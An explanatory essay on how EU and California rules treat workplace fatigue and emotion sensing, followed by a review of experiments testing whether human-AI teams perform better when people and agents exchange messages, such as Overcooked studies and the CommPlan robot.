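These rules apply differently to two kinds of product. The mine-safety company Wenco sells the SmartCap, a headband that estimates fatigue from EEG and warns the wearer. The other kind listens to call-centre workers. In a letter quoted by the California committee, the state's labour federation says that MetLife and Humana used Verint software to monitor whether workers sounded happy and receptive. According to the letter, the software suggested changes during calls and reported to supervisors which workers had needed the most suggestions. Suppose a similar tool estimated a worker's frustration from their voice.

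| Rule | EEG band that detects fatigue | Voice tool that detects frustration |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Outside the ban, because fatigue is not an emotion | Banned unless it is strictly for medical or safety reasons |
| California's AB 1883, from January 2027 | Banned unless the safety clause covers it | Banned in an ordinary call centre |
| UNESCO's recommendation (not binding) | Needs explicit consent and transparency, with no monitoring of productivity | The same |

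Recital 18 does not list frustration as an emotion, but its list only gives examples, and frustration is close to anger, which is listed. The call centre would probably not qualify for the safety exception, because a worker's annoyance does not put anyone in danger. It could still use the tool on its customers in the EU, because the ban protects only people at work and in education.

The fatigue band is the harder case. The AI Act's rule depends on what a system infers, so a mine in Sweden can use the band to detect fatigue, but the operator would have to reassess whether its use is legal if a software update added an estimate of mood. California's rule on neural data depends on what the device collects, so the purpose matters only under the disputed safety clause. A Californian mine could avoid the dispute by using a camera to measure how long a driver's eyes are closed. The camera collects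 no neural data, and fatigue is not obviously an "emotional state", a term the law does not define.

European law may move closer to California's. Leaked drafts of a Quality Jobs Act would ban employers from using AI on workers' brain data, except to detect fatigue or for safety, according to *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026). The fatigue band would probably stay legal under those drafts, but they could change before becoming law.

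EU data protection law applies to the band alongside the AI Act. It requires that people give consent freely, which is hard to establish when the person asking controls their pay. An employer would usually need another legal basis, such as a duty to keep the workplace safe, and would then have to justify how much data it collects.

### How much the safeguards protect

**Processing on the device.** A fatigue band could analyse EEG itself, vibrate when the wearer is drowsy and delete the recording, which would leave the employer nothing to search later. Wenco instead stores SmartCap data in the cloud and offers software for reporting and monitoring. It states that the customer owns the data, and the customer is the mine, not the miner. Processing on the device stops recordings from spreading, but it would not have made the persuasive chatbot harmless, because a headset could store all its heartbeat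 data locally and still send the chatbot the word "agitated".

**Visible estimates.** People can correct a system's estimate of their state if it is displayed, but the estimate is uncertain, and Wei and colleagues advise also showing how the system uses the data. They want a permanent sign that an AI has access to body signals, and a clear indication when it uses them to shape a reply. That seems right for a chatbot, since a label such as "stress: 62%" doesn't show how the reply has changed. Someone trying to work out why a machine has taken over their task would need the estimate as well. Nobody in the study saw such a display, so its effect on persuasion is unknown.

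**A mode with no sensing.** Wei and colleagues argue that people should be able to turn adaptation off during a conversation without losing the service, and that this should remove the instructions as well as the data. Otherwise a chatbot might go on guessing at people's emotions from what they say. At work, turning the sensor off can itself give something away. Suppose 20% of drivers on a night shift are exhausted, and that 60% of those drivers switch off their fatigue bands, compared with 10% of the others. The probability that a driver who switches off is exhausted is then

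$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.12}{0.20} = 60\%.$$

A manager who can see which drivers opted out has a strong clue about who is tired, even without any brain recordings. Opting out protects drivers only if the manager can't see who did it, or if enough rested drivers also opt out.

**Limits on use by employers.** Limiting what an employer may do with the data addresses the imbalance of power more directly. A mine could agree to use fatigue alarms only to stop trucks and arrange rest, never to set pay, discipline drivers or choose whom to lay off. Such limits are hard to enforce, because a driver who loses a bonus can't easily prove that an alarm was the reason. Wei and colleagues propose a log of which signals a system had, when it passed them to the model and which instructions were active. An inspector could use it to check how a system had used people's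 data, provided the log also covered managers' access. The log would itself be sensitive, so it should contain no more of the raw signals than an inspection needs.

These limits matter more than on-device processing when the employer legitimately needs to know something, such as when a supervisor has to send a relief driver. For a chatbot that someone uses at home, a real off switch matters more, because they can turn the sensing off without risking their job.

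### When sensing protects people

Some people can't report their own state in time. A haul truck driver who nods off for three seconds at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres while unable to warn anyone. Drivers may also hide their tiredness because they fear losing a shift, and their colleagues on foot bear much of the risk. A sensor is valuable here because it works without a report from the driver, which is also why hidden sensing is worrying in a chatbot.

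Business groups made a version of this argument against an earlier draft of the California law. According to the committee, they wanted to keep tools that detect unsafe driving or recognise shouts and calls for help. Oakland Privacy, which supported the law, replied that other methods could do these jobs just as well. That is plausible for calls for help, which an alarm button or a radio can often handle, but less so for microsleeps, since a sleeping driver can't use either. A camera is a serious alternative to EEG for detecting microsleeps, and it reveals less to an employer about the driver's other mental states.

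The safety argument also depends on the device working. The committee says it is an open question whether commercial monitoring tools are accurate, and an employer that relies on a poor detector might let a tired driver continue because no alarm has sounded. Shorter shifts and more rest prevent fatigue without measuring anyone. If a mine used its sensors to justify longer shifts, drivers could be watched more closely without being any safer.

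For dangerous work such as driving at a mine, a sensible arrangement would be for a fatigue detector to warn the driver first and alert a supervisor only if the driver carries on. The driver would keep their pay while resting, and the mine would delete the readings at the end of the shift unless there had been an accident. An employer could reasonably make the device compulsory, like a hard hat, but should first show that it detects fatigue reliably in the employer's own drivers and that a less intrusive device would not be enough.

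## Whether telling the AI more makes teams perform better

Explaining a decision, answering questions and wearing a sensor all burden people, usually on the grounds that the person and the AI will work better together. The National Academies left open whether they do. Since then, clarifying questions have improved pictures and software repairs, and well-timed offers of help have improved quiz scores. In those experiments, though, nothing else was happening while people answered, unlike in a kitchen or cockpit, where events continue while someone types a message.

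Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, describe a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) in which human-AI teams did not, on average, outperform the better of the person or the AI working alone. The teams gained more in creating content than in making decisions.

### What a fair test needs

To test whether telling an AI more helps the team, researchers need to compare two versions of the same AI, one that receives what the person tells it and one that doesn't. The person must also know something useful that the AI can't see, for example that a certain bridge ices over. If both already have the same information, messages can do little but take up time. Researchers also need to measure performance, effort and the feeling of being understood separately, because people may feel better understood by an AI teammate that is no more useful to them.

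A third group, who sent messages that the AI never received, would make the test more informative. Comparing them with people who couldn't send messages would show how much composing and sending messages hurts team performance, and comparing them with people whose messages arrived would show how much the information helped the AI. None of the experiments below had such a group.

### A kitchen with and without messages

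*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) came close to this design. People played a version of the cooking game Overcooked with an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model. Each person and the agent shared a narrow, ring-shaped kitchen and made three kinds of burger against the clock. They earned 15 to 25 points for each burger and lost 10 for a missed order or wrong dish. People sent messages by clicking buttons such as "We need beef", and the agent wrote messages of fewer than ten words.

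The researchers recruited 80 people and kept the data from 68. They randomly assigned each person to one of four arrangements for sending messages. Each person played three games with an ordinary agent and three with one that regularly wrote itself a summary of the person's habits and plans. The scores below are averages of each person's best game with each agent.

| Who could send messages | People | Score with the ordinary agent | Score with the agent that modelled the person | Felt understood (1 to 5, both agents) |
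|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 | 3.85 |
| Only the AI | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 | 3.53 |
| Only the person | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 | 3.80 |
| Nobody | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 | 3.64 |

Teams did best when they could not send messages and worst when messages went both ways. The difference was about 15 points, the value of one lettuce burger, or roughly half a standard deviation. The communication arrangement had a statistically significant effect. Teams with two-way messages also had 0.77 more failures, such as missed orders and kitchen fires, than teams in which only the person could send messages.

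Zhang and colleagues think messages distracted people from a fast game. Players moved with the keyboard but had to use the mouse to send a message, which they said added to their workload and hurt their play. Most of those who received messages found them hard to follow and watched what the agent did instead, but some found them useful for avoiding work the agent was already doing.

The study gives much less evidence about what happens when people tell an AI more, because nearly everyone who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game. The fairest comparison for this question is between teams in which only the person could send messages and teams in which nobody could. They differed by 7 points, which could easily be chance in groups of 17 and 18. People also had little to tell the agent, since both players could see the whole kitchen, all the orders and each other's movements. The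 agent couldn't see what the person meant to do next, but it could often work that out by watching.

The agent that modelled the person didn't raise scores either. Zhang and colleagues report that it made people feel better understood (a fairly small standardised effect of 0.34) and did so in every group, but their table of averages doesn't support this. In the group where only the person could send messages, people felt less understood by this agent than by the ordinary one (3.59 compared with 4.00). Across all 68 people, the difference in its favour was less than a tenth of a point.

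### Showing people what the AI has understood

If an AI has to infer a person's goal, it could display its guess so that the person can correct it. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested this with 279 people in an online game. Each person walked to one of four stations, and an agent had to work out which one from the person's movements, then bring the right tool. The score was the number of steps until the agent arrived. One group never saw which stations the agent still considered possible, another always saw them, and a third could press a button to see them.

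The display did not significantly affect the number of steps (F = 0.036, p = 0.965) or the time taken (F = 0.075, p = 0.928). Given the number of participants, the F value for steps means that the display accounted for about 0.03% of the variation. Workload on the NASA-TLX did not differ significantly either (p = 0.235).

Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.11), so the claim in the paper's subtitle that sharing these beliefs "boosts collaboration perception" rests on people's written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and the first author checked. Of the people who never saw the guesses, 36% expressed confusion about the agent, while 49% of those who always saw them described deliberately trying to influence it. This suggests the display changed how people thought about the agent, though the comments are weaker evidence than a rating scale would have been.

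Amitai and colleagues suggest that reading the display may have briefly overloaded people at critical moments, or that some misread it and chose worse routes. A simpler possibility is that people didn't need the display. Many who never saw the agent's guesses said they had tried to signal their destination early, and a clear route already conveyed it well. The display also gave people no new way to tell the agent their goal except by walking, whereas a button marked "station 3" would have removed the need for inference.

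*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (August 2026) had 38 participants play four short games of Overcooked with an agent that announced its intentions in speech, in text or not at all. Teams with announcements scored 114 on average and teams without them scored 125. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was only large enough to detect large effects. People who heard spoken announcements rated their bond with the agent at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for those whose agent made no announcements.

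One participant complained that they couldn't tell the agent to change what it was doing, so it had to guess what they wanted. Another wanted the agent to notice a player's mistakes and suggest corrections instead of announcing its own plans. Adding a text box would not have satisfied either participant, because the agent had no model of its partner. The agent also chose its next small task again at every moment, so it often abandoned a task it had just announced. The researchers think the agent's speech led people to expect that it would do what it said.

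### When each side knows something the other needs

In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave people and an AI different information. Two players sat on opposite sides of a virtual table and had to put each object in the right one of four bins. Each player knew only some of the rules, such as that two objects belong in the same bin, and neither knew enough to finish alone. On each turn, a player could move an object, share a rule or ask for one, so sending a message took a turn, just as moving an object did.

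Thirty people played 12 games each with four versions of the same agent. One version could share and request information, one could only share it, one could mainly request it, and one could do neither. People took about as many steps with the silent agent as with the fully communicative one, but found the silent agent more confusing.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks that communication doesn't improve performance when each side has private information, because players could also learn from the game itself. When language models played each other without communicating, they made more rule-breaking placements, which the game rejected. Each rejection used up a move but revealed something about where the object belonged, much as a partner's answer would. Trial and error is a reasonable substitute for asking when a mistake uses up one move, but a bad one when a mistake could send a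 confidential draft to the wrong Sam.

In a November experiment reported in *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), a model relied on a person's written description to reproduce a target layout over several turns. The results matched the target less closely than when another language model gave the instructions, mostly because of differences in the proportions of individual elements. People added details gradually, while most of the instructing models described the whole layout in their first message.

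The researchers think language conveys the overall structure of a layout better than its finer proportions. If so, another form of input, such as dragging the corner of a box, would help more than further talk. The study included no pairs of people, so a human listener might have had the same trouble with the instructions.

### Why more communication can hurt

Suppose a message takes the person $c$ seconds. The AI lacks the information with probability $u$, and if it lacks it, it receives the message in time and acts on it correctly with probability $a$. If all that happens, the team saves $b$ seconds. Sending the message is worthwhile on average when

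$$u \times a \times b > c.$$

In a fast kitchen, a message might take 3 seconds and save 10. If the AI can guess the information 60% of the time and makes good use of a message 70% of the time, the expected saving is $0.4 \times 0.7 \times 10 = 2.8$ seconds. That is less than the message takes, so the person should keep cooking. A driver who says "it ices over" also spends about 3 seconds, but may avoid a 20-minute detour. The remark would be worth making even if the planner understood it only one time in ten.

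The cost $c$ includes attention as well as time, and depends on how the exchange works. Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022) studied communication styles for the US Army in *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*. According to Zhang and colleagues, styles that involve feedback can increase people's workload. Amitai and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt interrupted by a robot's questions about their intentions, although the researchers measured no harm to performance.

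Delay lowers $a$. In the burger game, GPT-4o mini was too slow to choose each movement, so fixed rules controlled the agent from moment to moment and the language model occasionally sent changes of plan. Each change came with a condition, such as that a fire was still burning, so that the agent would not act on an outdated order. Faster models should reduce this problem, but a person's message can also be outdated by the time they finish writing it.

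An AI can also fail to use information it has. When GPT-4o played the bin game with a copy of itself, it succeeded 51% of the time. Peng and colleagues then added a program that worked out what the known rules implied and rejected moves that broke them. Success rose to 80%, even though the partner had no more information to share than before. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, found a similar problem in teams of only language models, which sometimes failed to select or use the right evidence even when their messages contained enough of it. They also found that agents that reported only a probability could discard information their partners needed.

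Messages can also be redundant, which makes $u$ small. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), more communication between AI agents did not improve results, and teams that used the weakest of three models lost 4.4 to 7.1 points. Most messages were progress reports to a lead agent that would receive each worker's results anyway. Because these messages passed between AI agents, the burden on human attention can't be the only reason that extra messages fail to help.

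### Deciding when to communicate

One option is to have a program, called a communications manager, manage messages. It would track the team's goals, the progress of its plan and the user's mental state. It could hold a question until the user was less busy, or drop it if it no longer mattered to the plan. But it would depend on workload estimates, which are still unreliable, so it might interrupt at the wrong moment or withhold a message the user needs.

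*Navigating Team Cognition* proposes a shared map called Goal Terrain, which would show people and machines the team's goals, its progress towards them and forecasts of whether they remain feasible. Its designers expect teams to spend less time communicating as a result. This is plausible if people can look up what they would otherwise have to ask, but someone still has to keep the map up to date.

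CommPlan, by contrast, has been tested with people and a real robot. *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) describes the system, which was built for a kitchen where a person makes sandwiches while a robot arm pours juice, and where the two cannot safely work at the same spot. The robot can say what it is about to do, ask "Where are you going?" or ask the person to make the next sandwich at a particular place. The person can tell the robot where they are going, whether or not it has asked.

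CommPlan treats speaking as one more action that the robot could take. The robot keeps a probability for each place the person might be heading. Every 0.3 seconds, it compares its possible movements and messages by simulating what might follow, then picks the one with the best expected result for the team. Delays and collisions lower the team's score, and so do messages. If the robot last spoke $t$ seconds ago, a new message costs

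$$\rho_a\,\rho_b^{\,1 - t/h}$$

until $h$ seconds have passed, and $\rho_a$ after that. The researchers set $\rho_a$ to 1, $\rho_b$ to 15 and $h$ to 3 seconds. A second message straight after the first therefore costs 15 points, one after 1.5 seconds costs 3.9, and one after 3 seconds or more costs 1.

The robot also assumes that people answer 90% of its questions, and that what it hears is correct 90% of the time. A question therefore has an 81% chance of producing a correct answer. Asking can be worth a point when the robot has no idea where the person is going, but not when it is already fairly sure.

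Fifteen people worked with three versions of the robot. One never spoke. Another followed hand-written rules, such as asking when no destination had a probability of at least 35% and announcing each new activity. The third used CommPlan.

| Robot | Team score (closer to zero is better) | Time to finish | Messages from the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292 | 95.4 s | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | −312 | 98.7 s | 4.4 |
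| CommPlan | −236 | 88.4 s | 5.4 |

CommPlan scored significantly better than both the robot with hand-written rules and the silent robot. The robot with hand-written rules sent only one message fewer on average than CommPlan but did no better than the silent robot, so the choice and timing of messages mattered more than their number. In MIT CSAIL's *Teaching robots workplace etiquette*, Li compares many such hand-written rules to a co-worker who "keeps bugging you on Slack".

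The differences in completion time were not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and people did not rate the three robots differently. Communication also went both ways, so CommPlan may have done best mainly because the robot told people where to go, rather than because of what they told it. Testing a version that could ask questions but not give instructions or announce its plans would separate the two effects.

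Anyone using CommPlan elsewhere would have to choose new penalties for its messages, which Unhelkar and colleagues found harder the more things the robot could say. They also assumed that everyone had the same 90% chance of answering the robot's questions, although some people ignore such questions and others enjoy them. In their comments, participants said they would have liked more "communication back and forth".
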